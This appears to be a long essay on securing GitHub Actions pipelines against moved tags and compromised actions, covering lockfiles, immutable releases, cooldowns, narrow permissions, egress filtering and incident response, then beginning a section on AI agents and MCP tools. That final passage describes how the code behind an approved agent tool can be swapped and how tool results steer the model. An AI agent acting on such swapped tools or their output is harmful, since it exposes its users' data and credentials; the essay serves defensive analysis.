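Git's manual calls reusing a published tag name "insane", and Git's creator, Linus Torvalds, warned in 2007 that silently overwriting a tag people had already fetched would be a serious security problem. GitHub nevertheless encourages action maintainers to move short tags such as `v7` to each new release. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflicting advice and measures how often tags change in practice.

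Software Heritage is an archive that visits public repositories repeatedly and keeps a snapshot from each visit. A comparison of successive snapshots of 328.4 million repositories, from February 2016 to October 2025, showed 10.2 million tag alterations in about 189,000 repositories. Only 45.5 million of the repositories had both tags and a usable history, and 0.41% of those had at least one altered tag.

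Deletions made up 94% of the tag alterations. The software company JetBrains deleted tens of thousands of tags from one large repository because they slowed Git down. That repository and 28 of its forks account for 742,919 deletions. A pipeline that calls a deleted tag fails, so its team finds out about the deletion.

The remaining 626,008 alterations were moves, in which the tag kept its name but pointed to something else. Of these moves, 68% changed the project's files. Another 30% changed only commit details, such as the date or author, and the rest changed only the kind of tag. The 68% therefore covers about 4% of all the alterations.

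Most of these moves were probably innocent, but the archive doesn't record why a maintainer moved a tag. Even a spelling correction counts as a content change, though at least 51% of the content changes added or removed a whole file. The counts are also too low, because the archive misses a move if someone restores the tag before the next visit. It could easily have missed the reviewdog attack, which lasted 110 minutes.

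Popular projects were more likely to have altered a tag. Among GitHub repositories, 0.02% of those with at most one star had done so, compared with 0.75% of those with more than 500. Some of this difference arises because popular projects are more likely to have tags and the archive visits them more often.

Rapaport and colleagues used Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix package manager, to test whether altered tags break real software. Each package definition records the expected hash of its source code. Thirty-two definitions named an altered tag. When the researchers rebuilt these packages without Nix's stored copies of the sources, seven failed to build, four because the tag no longer existed and three because it led to code that didn't match the recorded hash. The other 25 definitions matched, so they were probably written after the tags were altered.

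In the three mismatches, Nix refused to build the changed code, while a GitHub pipeline that called the same tags would have run it. The stored copies had also kept all seven packages working, so nobody needed to notice that their sources had changed or disappeared.

### A hash in the pipeline file

Houwing recounts that GitHub stopped accepting shortened commit hashes in 2021, which left the full 40-character hash as the only reference that fixes an action's code. In August 2025, GitHub let administrators require full hashes in every workflow and block a named action or a single version of one (GitHub, 2025). A block overrides any rule that would allow the action, so an administrator who hears of a compromise can block the hostile version before each team has edited its files.

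A hash doesn't fix the other actions that a pinned action calls by tag, and whoever writes the action decides how much its users can do about this. songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, a Japanese developer who publishes several actions, compares the two options:

- The author calls other actions by hash. Users get fixed code all the way down, but each update to an inner action requires a new release of the outer one. If the author stops publishing releases, users are stuck with the old inner version.
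- The author calls other actions by a short tag such as `@v7`, and users fix the commit in their own lockfiles. Users without a lockfile run whatever the tag points to, and repositories that require full hashes reject the action.

songmu thinks the second option will be attractive once most users have lockfiles, but GitHub's developers currently recommend the first.

### Releases that maintainers can't change

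An action's maintainers can protect everyone who uses a version by publishing it as an immutable release. GitHub introduced the feature in August 2025, and it is off by default. It covers only releases published through GitHub, so a Git tag with no release attached can still be moved to a different commit.

Turning on immutable releases doesn't protect older versions. According to Houwing (2026), in *What should @v1 mean?*, maintainers have to republish those as immutable releases, and should tidy them first because they can't correct them afterwards. On 29 November 2026 he checked six popular actions, including some from GitHub, Docker and Microsoft, and found that all six still had changeable releases. All 58 releases of `actions/checkout` were changeable, including the latest, `v7.0.1`. Some releases of `actions/setup-node` were changeable, but version 7.1.0 was immutable.

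Short tags such as `v1` are movable by design, because attaching an immutable release to one would freeze it and users would stop getting updates. The maintainers of `setup-uv`, an action that installs a Python tool, stopped publishing short tags, citing the tj-actions attack. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* explains that since version 8, `astral-sh/setup-uv@v8` doesn't work and users have to write a full version such as `v8.1.0`. This prevents automatic upgrades, but users are protected from an attacker moving `v8.1.0` itself only if the release is immutable or they pin to a hash.

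Users can't turn the feature on for someone else's action, and Aqua suspects that the Trivy attacker used it to lock malicious versions in place. *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) therefore also advises maintainers to limit how many people and credentials have write access and to require two-factor login. It warns users that GitHub's verified-creator badge helps identify a publisher but doesn't prove that the code is safe.

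### A copy in the team's own repository

A team that copies an action into its own repository no longer depends on the original owner's tags or passwords, or on the original staying available. When GitHub disabled `actions-cool/issues-helper` in May 2026, every job that called it failed, but a pipeline with its own clean copy would have kept working.

Some companies go further and allow only actions from their own repositories. GitHub documents this setting for large organisations and notes that it blocks even GitHub's own checkout action, so those companies also need their own version of that action.

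A team that copies actions into its own repository has to watch for fixes, copy them over and read them. Tools such as *actionspack* can do part of this. It copies actions that consist of further steps into the local repository and records their versions in its own lockfile. It leaves JavaScript and container actions where they are and calls them by hash. A copied action can still download code when it runs, so the team has to copy or check that code as well.

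Rapaport and colleagues found a copy that gave no protection, `zendesk/changed-files`, which is a fork or mirror of `tj-actions/changed-files`. On 14 March 2025, the day the original was attacked, 346 of the copy's tags moved to the same hostile commit, though at least 340 of them had not changed for 148 days or more. The copy probably synchronised automatically with the original, but the archive doesn't show how the tags moved. A team that relies on a copy for protection has to bring in changes by hand or through a pull request that someone reads.

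### What GitHub's lockfiles record

In March 2026 GitHub planned to list the locked commits in a new section of each workflow file. The version it released in October puts them in one separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. A developer installs an extension to GitHub's command-line program and runs `gh actions-lock`. The extension looks up each action that the workflows call, follows the calls inside those actions, and writes down the commits it finds. van Kemenade ran it on a small project whose workflow had called the checkout action by hash. The extension changed that call to `actions/checkout@v7.0.1` and moved the hash to the lockfile. For a workflow that calls an invented action, `example-org/resize-images`, the main parts of the lockfile would look like this:

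```yaml
workflows:
    '.github/workflows/images.yml':
        - 'example-org/resize-images@v2.1.0'
dependencies:
    'example-org/resize-images@v2.1.0':
        ref: 'v2.1.0'
        commit: 'sha1-<commit hash>'
        owner_id: <number of the owner>
        repo_id: <number of the repository>
```

The first part lists the workflows that use locking and the actions each one needs. The second part has one entry per action. `ref` is the tag in the workflow file, and `commit` is the code to run. The two numbers identify the owner and the repository on GitHub. If someone deletes a repository and another person creates a new one with the same name, the numbers will be different. *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub uses the numbers to check, at run time, that the repository is still the one the team locked.

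The lockfile solves the problem of nested calls for most pipelines. For example, if a pipeline uses a hypothetical action `upload-site@v2` that calls `setup-uploader@v1`, the extension records a commit for both. If the owner of `setup-uploader` moves `v1`, the next run still uses the recorded commit, even though the pipeline file doesn't list that action. GitHub also applies the lock before any step runs, which the community tools that Nesbitt described can't do.

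Some older tools and settings need adjusting for lockfiles. According to van Kemenade, versions of the scanner zizmor before 1.32.0 still recommend replacing the tags with hashes. Heaton warns that once a workflow uses locking, GitHub compares an organisation's list of permitted actions with the locked commits, so an entry such as `actions/checkout@v6` stops matching. The Hacker News reports that lockfiles don't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition companies run on their own machines.

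### When the file and the lockfile disagree

A developer might change a workflow and forget to update the lockfile, or someone might alter the lockfile alone. re_taro_ (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか*, built a test repository to see how GitHub handles each case. The test workflow called version 4.2.2 of the checkout action, with an ordinary command before and after it. Each branch contained one mismatch between the workflow and the lockfile. The results were the same whether re_taro_ ran the workflow by pushing the branch or by opening a pull request.

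| Discrepancy | What GitHub did |
|---|---|
| The workflow called a version missing from the lockfile | Refused to start the run |
| The workflow called an extra action missing from the lockfile | Refused to start the run |
| The lockfile listed a different version from the workflow | Refused to start the run |
| The lockfile gave the commit just before version 4.2.2 | Ran the older commit |
| The lockfile gave a commit from another project | Started the job but stopped before the first step |
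| The lockfile had an entry that no workflow used | Ran normally |
| The lockfile didn't list the workflow at all | Looked up the tag and ran normally |

If an entry is missing, GitHub creates no job rather than falling back on the tag. The missing job is somewhat inconvenient, as is having the reason shown only on GitHub's website, but a forgotten update can't bring back the old risk unnoticed.

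The older commit is more worrying. The workflow still called `v4.2.2` and the run succeeded, but it executed different code. An attacker who can change the lockfile could use this to bring back a version with a known flaw. Reviewers may well skip a machine-generated file, and the line they usually read would look normal.

The extension can catch this with `gh actions-lock --verify`, which compares the lockfile with the workflows and the actions' repositories without changing anything. The command reported all seven of re_taro_'s discrepancies, and GitHub recommends running it on every pull request. Heaton also suggests naming an owner for `actions.lock` and the workflow folder in the repository's `CODEOWNERS` file, which lists who must approve changes to particular files.

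The table's last row leaves another gap, since anyone who can add a workflow file can leave its actions unlocked. GitHub's Require lockfile policy blocks such workflows, and administrators can set it for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. Heaton tests the policy against an attack from early October 2026, in which someone used about 1,900 stolen GitHub accounts to push a fake security-audit workflow into more than 30,000 repositories. The workflow sent the repositories' secrets to the attacker. No tag had moved, so a lockfile alone would have made no difference. The policy would have forced the attacker to add a matching lockfile entry, which is easy for someone who can already push files.

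### Impostor commits and the branch rule

Lockfiles also check which repository a commit belongs to, which a rule requiring hashes does not do. According to The Hacker News, a locked commit has to exist on a branch of the action's own repository. A stranger can push to a fork but can't add a branch to `actions/checkout`, so an entry that names a commit found only in the fork fails the check.

The documentation that re_taro_ summarises states the rule slightly differently, requiring the commit to be reachable through the history of the recorded tag or branch. Both versions exclude a fork's commit listed under a genuine tag, like the false checkout commit in Trivy's release pipeline. But if the attacker has moved the tag to an impostor commit, as happened to reviewdog, Trivy and `issues-helper`, that commit would satisfy the documentation's rule but not the stricter one. re_taro_'s experiment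 can't show which version is correct, because the rejected commit came from an unrelated project and GitHub couldn't find it at all.

This uncertainty matters mainly to teams that create or update a lockfile during an attack. A team that locked earlier keeps running the recorded commit even if the tag has moved. Even the strict rule would probably not stop an attacker who has stolen push access to an action, because they could put the malicious commit on a new branch. But the project's maintainers could then see that branch, whereas they had no sign of the commits in a fork.

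A strict check would also reject the many honest actions whose releases come from commits that belong to no branch.

### What a lock leaves out

When GitHub released lockfiles, it stated that they "don't determine whether a dependency is safe". Locking records the commit that a tag points to when the developer runs the extension. If the hostile commit passed the branch rule, a developer who first ran the extension on `changed-files@v45.0.7` on the evening of 14 March 2025 could have recorded that commit and kept running it after GitHub had cleaned up the tags. Teams should therefore read the code before they first lock it.

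The lock also doesn't cover calls to reusable workflows in other repositories. GitHub announced in its October preview that the extension would record "reusable workflow dependencies", but songmu points out that the documentation excludes the call itself, so a team has to write a commit hash there. Only the owner of the shared workflow can lock the actions inside it. The extension's developers explained that companies mostly use reusable workflows for their own code, where a strict lock would be a nuisance.

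Actions kept in the same repository as the workflow pose a smaller risk. The usual path, which begins with `./`, loads their files from the runner's workspace, which an earlier step may have changed. To avoid this, songmu advises beginning the path with `$/`, so that GitHub takes the files from the commit that started the run and applies its lockfile properly.

A lockfile's largest omission is code that arrives during the run. Of the 13 pieces of outside code in the Python project's release pipeline, a lockfile would pin the four actions but none of the nine downloads. It doesn't cover packages installed by a command or the software that GitHub preinstalls on the runner. The Hacker News warns that an action packaged as a Docker container may build its image when the pipeline runs and fetch new components. Even actions that work as intended often choose versions during the run. In the online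 discussion of a community tool, gjtorikian's *Gh-actions-lockfile*, the commenter woodruffw gives the example of `setup-python`, which may use the Python already on the runner one day and a newly released version the next.

Teams can close part of this gap with package manager lockfiles. They can also specify a tool's exact version when an action has a setting for it. For a downloaded script or program, they need a checksum stored in their own repository, which would have protected Codecov's customers.

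### An update is a new review

A team that locks its pipelines stops receiving fixes automatically, so most use a bot to propose updates. Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, changes the workflow and the lockfile in the same pull request. Suppose the checkout action releases an invented version 7.0.2. The important part of the proposal would look like this:

```diff
- uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
+ uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.2

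-       commit: 'sha1-3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1'
+       commit: 'sha1-<commit of v7.0.2>'
```

Someone who approves this update has read only two version numbers and a hash, because the changed code is in the action's repository. A reviewer should open GitHub's comparison of the old and new commits there, and also check the lockfile for new actions, since an update can bring in a transitive dependency that the team has never seen. If the old and new commits carry the same version number, a tag has moved, and the reviewer should find out why before merging.

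Many JavaScript actions are harder to review because the runner executes a generated file in their repository that is thousands of lines long. A team can't read such a file for each of a dozen actions every week. It can reasonably focus mostly on actions that share a job with valuable credentials, and remove actions that save it only a line or two of code.

The project's checks may run the new version before anyone approves it, as with Renovate's proposals during the tj-actions attack. According to songmu, GitHub restricts the permissions of actions that run on Dependabot's proposals, so a hostile version can steal less.

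### Waiting before an update

Bots can also hold back a new version until it has been public for some time, a delay called a cooldown. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026. The delay is meant to give other people time to discover a hostile release.

Suppose hostile code stays available for *L* days before anyone removes it, and a team waits *D* days before taking a new version. If *L* is less than *D*, the team never runs the hostile code. Otherwise it is exposed for *L* − *D* days. With a three-day delay, this gives:

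| Attack | *L* | Exposure after a three-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| `tj-actions/changed-files`, 2025 | 17 to 21 hours | None |
| Codecov, 2021 | 60 days | 57 days |

The tj-actions attacker moved the tags at 16:57 on 14 March. A bot with a three-day delay starting then would have held the change back until 16:57 on 17 March, nearly two days after GitHub restored the clean tags. The altered Codecov script first appeared on 31 January 2021, so the same delay would have ended on 3 February, eight weeks before the attack ended. To avoid the Codecov attack completely, a team would have needed to wait more than two months before every update.

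The Codecov calculation also makes the generous assumption that a team could choose when to take a new version of the script. Customers' pipelines fetched the newest copy on every run, so teams could not delay an update. Anyone who called `changed-files` by tag had the same problem. A delay works only for steps that the team has already fixed to a commit, a checksum or a copy.

The start date of the waiting period also matters. The tj-actions attacker changed versions that had been public for months, and the Trivy attacker copied the old commits' dates. A bot that counts from the release or commit date would treat the waiting period as long over. Counting from the day the bot first detects the new hash avoids this, though not in every case. The tags of `issues-helper` had pointed to hostile code since May, so when the action came back online for nine days in September, a three-day wait that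 began in May would already have been over.

Even a short delay before installing new releases protects against many attacks, because security companies scan releases as they appear. Heaton describes two poisoned versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, which an attacker published on 17 November 2026. The security company Elastic flagged the first within six minutes, and PyPI removed both within the hour, so waiting one day would have avoided them. A build that installed either version may have lost its secrets at once. When researchers at Stony Brook University planted cloud keys in 300 public container images, someone used the first key eight seconds after publication. No comparable scan found the altered Codecov script, which was on Codecov's own storage and alternated with the genuine one.

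The delay also applies to fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the version a team runs, a three-day wait gives them three more days to do so. Delays also add up along a chain of actions. In songmu's example, an action's author waits a week before updating an inner action, and the action's users wait another week before taking the new release, so a fix to the inner action takes at least two weeks to reach them. Teams that had merged the hostile `changed-files` hash needed the correction on 15 March 2025, but a bot that waited three days would have kept them on the hostile commit until 18 March.

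A team can let an urgent fix skip the wait if a published security advisory names the version the team is running and someone reads the change first. A commit title isn't enough to justify skipping the wait, because the Trivy attacker labelled the false checkout commit as a security fix.

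## Limiting the damage a compromised step can do

Even if a team pins every action to a commit it has reviewed, an action can still download malicious code during the run, as happened to customers who had pinned Codecov's action in 2021. A careful team therefore assumes that one of its reviewed steps will eventually be compromised, and sets up the pipeline so that the step can access little of value.

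According to OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit software security foundation, an attacker whose code runs in a workflow can steal secrets by printing them to the log, sending them to an outside address or hiding them in files the run saves. The attacker can also misuse a repository token with write permission.

### The same hostile step in two pipelines

Suppose a team publishes a Python package and uses the invented action `example-org/report-tests`, which turns test results into a readable summary. The team has locked version 3.1.0. But the action downloads a small program when it runs, and an attacker has replaced that program. The team might do all its work in one job:

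```yaml
name: Release
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
env:
  PYPI_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PYPI_TOKEN }}
jobs:
  release:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
      - run: make test
      - uses: example-org/report-tests@v3.1.0
      - run: make build
      - run: ./publish.sh
```

The repository dates from before February 2023 and still has GitHub's original settings. The file has no `permissions` section, so the repository token can write to almost everything in the project. The `env` lines pass the PyPI token to every step.

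Alternatively, the team might split the work and grant rights job by job:

```yaml
name: Release
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
      - run: make test
      - uses: example-org/report-tests@v3.1.0
  publish:
    needs: test
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
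    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
      - run: make build
      - run: ./publish.sh
```

The line `permissions: {}` removes every permission from the token, and each job gets back only the permissions it lists. `environment: release` ties the job to a GitHub environment, a named deployment target that can hold its own secrets and require a person to approve each run. `id-token: write` lets the job prove its identity to the package registry, so the team no longer needs to store a PyPI token.

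The hostile program runs in both pipelines, with these results:

| Target | One job, broad rights | Two jobs, narrow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing credential | The PyPI token, which works from anywhere until someone revokes it | None |
| Repository token | Can change code and releases until the job ends | Can read the project's files until the job ends |
| The next release | The attacker can alter the files before `make build` packages them | The publish job fetches clean files on another machine |
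| Test result | The attacker can hide a failure | The attacker can hide a failure |
| Shared cache | The attacker can plant files | The attacker can plant files, unless the team makes the test job's access read-only |

In the narrow pipeline, a hidden failure could still let the team publish a faulty version, though the code would be the team's own. The cache matters if `make build` restores saved packages from it. In June 2026 GitHub stopped workflows that outsiders can start from writing to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). That change doesn't help here, because a push to `main` is a trusted trigger. The team would have to limit cache access itself with a newer setting, `cache-mode`, which can be applied to a workflow or a single job.

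### What narrow rights would have changed

The workflow in `elementary-data` that ran a stranger's comment as code had no `permissions` section, according to Nesbitt, so its token had write access to the project by default. The stranger used the token to push a commit under the forged name of GitHub's automation account and to start the project's release workflow. If the workflow had set `contents: read`, the commands in the comment would still have run, but the token could not have pushed the commit or started the release.

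Making a job's repository token read-only doesn't restrict the job's other credentials. The tests of `changed-files` used a personal token that could write to the repository regardless of the workflow's permissions. If the maintainers had kept that token out of the test job, the attacker would have found only the job's own token, which soon expired. That would probably have stopped the attack on 23,000 repositories, at least by that route.

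A separate signing job would have kept HashiCorp's signing key off the machine where Codecov's uploader ran in 2021. If LiteLLM's maintainers were right that attackers got in through the Trivy scan, a separate publishing job would likewise have kept the package's publishing credential away from the scanner, which doesn't need it.

Teams have to do this separation themselves. In its March roadmap, GitHub proposed tying secrets to a particular branch, environment or workflow file, so that a modified workflow would not receive them. It also planned to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets. It aimed to make the scoped secrets generally available in six months.

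Separate jobs also make pipelines more complicated. Jobs don't share files, so a team has to pass results between them, and any shared storage can carry an attack from one job to another, as the poisoned cache did at Ultralytics. GitHub's June change to the cache would have blocked this route because the attacker started from a pull request.

Some attackers push their own workflow instead of compromising a third-party step, as happened at SpotBugs. GitHub's workflow execution protections, released in preview in 2026, let administrators decide who may start workflows and with which triggers. With these protections, write access to a repository no longer implies the right to run its pipelines (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). A rule that allowed only established maintainers to start workflows would have blocked the SpotBugs run, which came from a newly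 added account, unless the stolen token also let the attacker change the rule.

### Credentials that expire

Most of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public logs after the tj-actions attack were temporary tokens that soon expired. The SpotBugs attacker could still use a stolen personal token after three months, whereas a one-hour token would have expired long before then.

GitHub recommends replacing stored keys with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for a user or program to another. When a package registry accepts this proof, developers call the arrangement trusted publishing. It works as follows:

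1. The package's maintainers tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the publish job runs, it asks GitHub for a signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. The job sends the statement to the registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with its own record.
4. If they match, the registry returns an upload token that soon expires.

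The Ultralytics attackers published two hostile versions built from the poisoned cache, then two more. Houwing writes that they uploaded the second pair directly, with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. If the project had relied entirely on trusted publishing, the attackers would have had no such token to steal, but the first two versions would still have gone out because the genuine workflow published them.

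Any step in the publish job can request the signed statement too. In the narrow pipeline above, `make build` may install packages from a public registry, and code in a hostile one could request an upload token. A stricter team would build the package in a job without `id-token: write` and pass the finished file to a small publish job for upload.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Most stolen secrets have to leave the runner over the network, and a pipeline usually contacts only a few addresses. A filter that allows only those addresses would have stopped the Codecov script from sending environment variables to the attacker's server. It would also have blocked the download of the second part of the hostile code in the tj-actions attack, if it listed exact addresses rather than allowing everything under `githubusercontent.com`.

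A network filter can't easily block GitHub itself. *Changelog #16* from Namespace, a company that rents out runners, describes an allowlist that includes the minimum addresses needed to communicate with GitHub. Such a filter would not have stopped the reviewdog attacker, who sent secrets out through GitHub's own logs. In the Trivy attack, blocking the attacker's address would have protected only pipelines without a personal token, because with a token the script could leave the data in a public repository instead.

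A hostile step with administrator rights on the runner may be able to switch off a network filter on the same machine. GitHub's roadmap therefore proposed a firewall outside the virtual machine, with one mode that only records traffic and another that blocks all traffic a team hasn't approved. GitHub planned to release a preview between September and December 2026.

On 20 October, GitHub (2026) began previewing a separate firewall for packages, available to Enterprise Cloud customers. It sits between runners or AI coding agents and the public registries, and can hold back new versions for a set period or check them against GitHub's database of known malware. Administrators must configure each machine to send its requests through the firewall.

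### Permissions for each step

Even in a pipeline with narrow permissions, all the steps of a job share its repository token. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) give the example of a real job that checks out a project, calls `changed-files` and then calls a reviewdog action that comments on pull requests. The reviewdog action needs permission to write to pull requests, so `changed-files` gets it too, and a hostile version of `changed-files` could approve an attacker's pull request. Their paper, *Granite*, proposes a modified runner that enforces permissions separately for each step.

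Granite keeps the real GitHub token in a separate program, the controller, and gives each step only a temporary pass that works only while that step runs. When the step contacts GitHub, the request goes through the controller, which uses the pass to identify the step, works out what permission the request needs and checks the step's policy. If the policy allows the request, the controller replaces the pass with the real token and forwards the request. A step that bypasses the controller and contacts GitHub directly has only the pass, which GitHub rejects.

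To create a policy, developers run the workflow with trusted versions of its actions while Granite records the permissions each step uses. They then review and approve the record.

Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories in October 2026. Using StepSecurity's database of the permissions that actions need, they classified 46.3% of the jobs as overprivileged, meaning at least one step held a permission that only another step needed. Much of this excess is harmless in public projects because it only allows steps to read data that is already public. Of the 39 jobs the researchers ran, 38 had a step that didn't use all the job's permissions, but the number fell to 14 when they excluded permissions to read public data.

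The researchers also wrote ten attacks on copies of eight projects, including axios, Node.js and Bootstrap. On GitHub's ordinary runner, the hostile actions could insert a backdoor, dismiss security alerts or approve a pull request. Granite blocked all ten, including seven that tried to get around it, but this doesn't rule out a method the researchers didn't think of. Granite made steps take 7.9% longer on average. Of 48 jobs they ran with and without Granite, 39 worked both ways, eight failed both ways, and one failed only under Granite because it withholds access to a Docker control the job needed.

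Granite works only on self-hosted runners and protects only the repository token, not stored secrets or personal tokens like the one stolen from the tj-actions bot. The token that leaked from Coinbase's workflow appears to have been a repository token, so a step-level policy could have limited what the attacker did with it. Even with Granite, a hostile step can alter a file that a later step commits with its own legitimate permission.

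Teams on GitHub's ordinary runners can at least use GitHub's own tool, Monitor and Advisor, to see which permissions a job used and remove the rest. The tool failed on 11 jobs that Granite handled, mostly because the runner lost its connection to GitHub after an hour.

### Baselines and moved tags

Pipelines do nearly the same work on every run, so unusual activity is easier to spot there than on a developer's laptop. StepSecurity noticed the tj-actions attack because a job contacted an address outside its network baseline, which is the record of addresses the job contacts in normal runs. When Sharma reproduced the attack, StepSecurity's tool was set to record connections without blocking them. With that setting, secrets may already be gone when an alert arrives, but the record helps a team find every run that contacted the same address.

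A legitimate update can add a new address too, so somebody has to investigate each alert. Network monitoring also misses secrets that leak through logs, and GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that automatic masking isn't guaranteed there. A team can search logs for long blocks of encoded text like those the reviewdog and tj-actions attacks left.

An alert on moved tags needs less judgement. A scheduled program records the commit behind each full version tag, such as `v45.0.7`, checks it against the current commit on GitHub every hour, and reports any difference. This would have caught the Trivy attack because the hashes changed, even though the dates and authors were forged. The program has to skip short tags such as `v7`, which are meant to move. False alarms on full version tags should be rare, since Rapaport and colleagues found few projects with altered tags.

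The interval between checks matters, though. The program would have ignored reviewdog's `v1` because it was a short tag. If an attacker moved a full version tag for the same 110 minutes, an hourly check would detect the change, but a daily check would have only about an 8% chance of running in that time.

### The order of response

When a team learns that one of its steps was hostile, the order of its work affects how much the attacker can still do.

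1. Stop the runs. An administrator can block the action for the whole organisation and cancel jobs in progress. A block on `trivy-action` would not have stopped pipelines that downloaded the hostile Trivy program with their own command, so those workflows would have needed disabling separately.
2. Find the affected runs. The team compares the times of the attack with its run history, including pipelines that reached the action through another one. Sharma warns that GitHub's code search doesn't always give accurate results, so a current inventory helps here. The team also saves a private copy of the logs, because it will have to delete the public ones.
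3. Revoke every credential together. This covers everything the machine held, even if it doesn't appear in the logs. To avoid the gap that Trivy's maintainers suspect in their own rotation, the team cancels all the old credentials before it stores any new ones.
4. Check what the stolen credentials did. The team looks for new members, briefly existing branches, unexpected package releases, unfamiliar public repositories and copied code. Replacing a token doesn't undo anything the thief did with it.

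A long search for affected runs gives the thief more time to use stolen credentials. If a team can't finish the search within hours, it is probably better to revoke the credentials of every pipeline that could have called the action, even if some were never exposed. Releases will stop while people set up new credentials, but missing a single credential can be worse, as happened with the leftover token at Ultralytics.

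The last check has to reach beyond the pipeline because, in Twilio's case, someone had copied the company's repositories before it knew that its credentials were exposed. The scale of the Trivy campaign makes such checks hard to complete. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, reports that researchers estimated hundreds of thousands of credentials were exposed, and that two of the group's operators were arrested in August. The arrests don't invalidate the credentials, and other people may hold copies.

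### Who should have to opt in

Nearly all the measures above are optional. Nesbitt argued in April 2026 that this is the main weakness of GitHub's approach, because security-conscious projects adopt optional protections and the rest assume the defaults are safe. The evidence mostly supports this. About two thirds of the Python packages Nesbitt scanned had at least one workflow without a `permissions` section. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that 71% of the organisations it studied had never pinned an action to a hash, and 38% had a workflow open to injected commands or dangerous triggers. Datadog sells a product that detects these faults, but its figures are consistent with the earlier surveys of loose references.

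GitHub has repeatedly said that stricter defaults would break existing workflows. Houwing's example is a setting GitHub added in 2022 that can stop workflows from approving pull requests. GitHub left approval allowed so that nothing would break. Nesbitt accepts that changes would break existing workflows, but thinks they should, because attackers keep exploiting those workflows. Nesbitt sees a fair case for caution with private projects, since a broken pipeline mostly hurts its owners. A public project that publishes packages also puts its users at risk.

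GitHub moved towards this position during 2026. Nesbitt had listed four changes that would be worth some broken builds:

| Change Nesbitt asked for in April | GitHub's position later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A read-only token in every public repository | Older repositories still have to opt in |
| No insertion of outsiders' text into shell commands | Recommends scanning workflows for it |
| No restoring of caches in `pull_request_target` jobs | These jobs can restore the main branch's cache but can't write to it by default |
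| Fixed references in any workflow that can request an identity statement | Lockfiles, which are optional |

The most disruptive change is the default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, which GitHub postponed from 2 November to 2 December. Until then, GitHub only reported which runs the rule would stop, except during two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, when affected workflows failed with an error message. Owners who need the trigger can allow it for particular workflow files. The delay and the trials suggest that GitHub was worried about breaking workflows.

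The block would have stopped the first break-ins at SpotBugs and Trivy, unless the owners had allowed the trigger. It would not have stopped the one at `elementary-data`, where the trigger was a comment on a pull request. GitHub acknowledges that other events that run with secrets are just as dangerous if the workflow executes a stranger's code. Thousands of projects called `changed-files` or `trivy-action` by tag, and most of them ran the hostile code from ordinary triggers. The block does not protect these projects, and the protections that would help them are still optional.

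Nesbitt has a separate objection to trusted publishing. PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io, the main registries for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust packages, adopted it to get rid of long-lived passwords. Nesbitt agrees that this is an improvement, but says it moved trust from thousands of maintainers' credentials to a single platform, GitHub. GitLab and Google Cloud Build can also vouch for publishers, though most such uploads to the big registries come from GitHub. An attacker who wants to poison a package now has good reason to study workflow files.

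For a single project, trusted publishing still looks safer than a stored password. A thief can use a stored password from anywhere, possibly years later, but has to run code in the right workflow to abuse trusted publishing. For the registries as a whole, though, one fault in GitHub Actions could affect many packages at once. Nesbitt therefore wants fixed references in every workflow that can request an identity statement. The action `softprops/action-gh-release`, for example, runs in many of the jobs that upload packages to PyPI, nearly always unpinned. If a thief moved its tags to hostile code, jobs using trusted publishing would have no password to steal, but the code could request an upload token in any job with permission to do so.

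## How the tool behind an agent's step can change after approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out. Approving an agent task graph, the written plan for such a program, has the same weakness as approving a workflow that calls `changed-files` by tag, because the reviewer reads a name and someone else controls which code that name refers to. Tool calls also carry risks that pipeline steps don't, because the model uses what the tools return to decide what to do next.

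### A plan with three tasks

Suppose a support team wants an agent to summarise each new ticket in the team's chat. In an invented format, the plan might look like this:

```yaml
name: Ticket summary
on: new_ticket

tasks:
  read:
    tool: get_ticket
    input: { id: <number of the new ticket> }

  summarise:
    needs: read
    instructions: Summarise the ticket in three sentences.

  post:
    needs: summarise
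    tool: post_message
    input: { channel: support, text: <the summary> }
```

The tasks `read` and `post` call tools, while the model performs `summarise` itself. A reviewer can see that the agent reads one ticket, summarises it, then posts to one channel. A colleague would probably approve the plan within a minute.

### How the agent finds a tool

The agent's software connects the names `get_ticket` and `post_message` to the programs that run when the agent uses them. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It can run on the user's computer, often as a package from a public registry, or on its provider's machines, where the agent reaches it over the internet.

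The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes an exchange in four steps:

1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a tool definition for each one, with its name, description and input format.
3. The model reads the definitions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The software sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result for the model to read.

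The definition of `get_ticket` might be:

```json
{
  "name": "get_ticket",
  "description": "Get the text of a support ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "id": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

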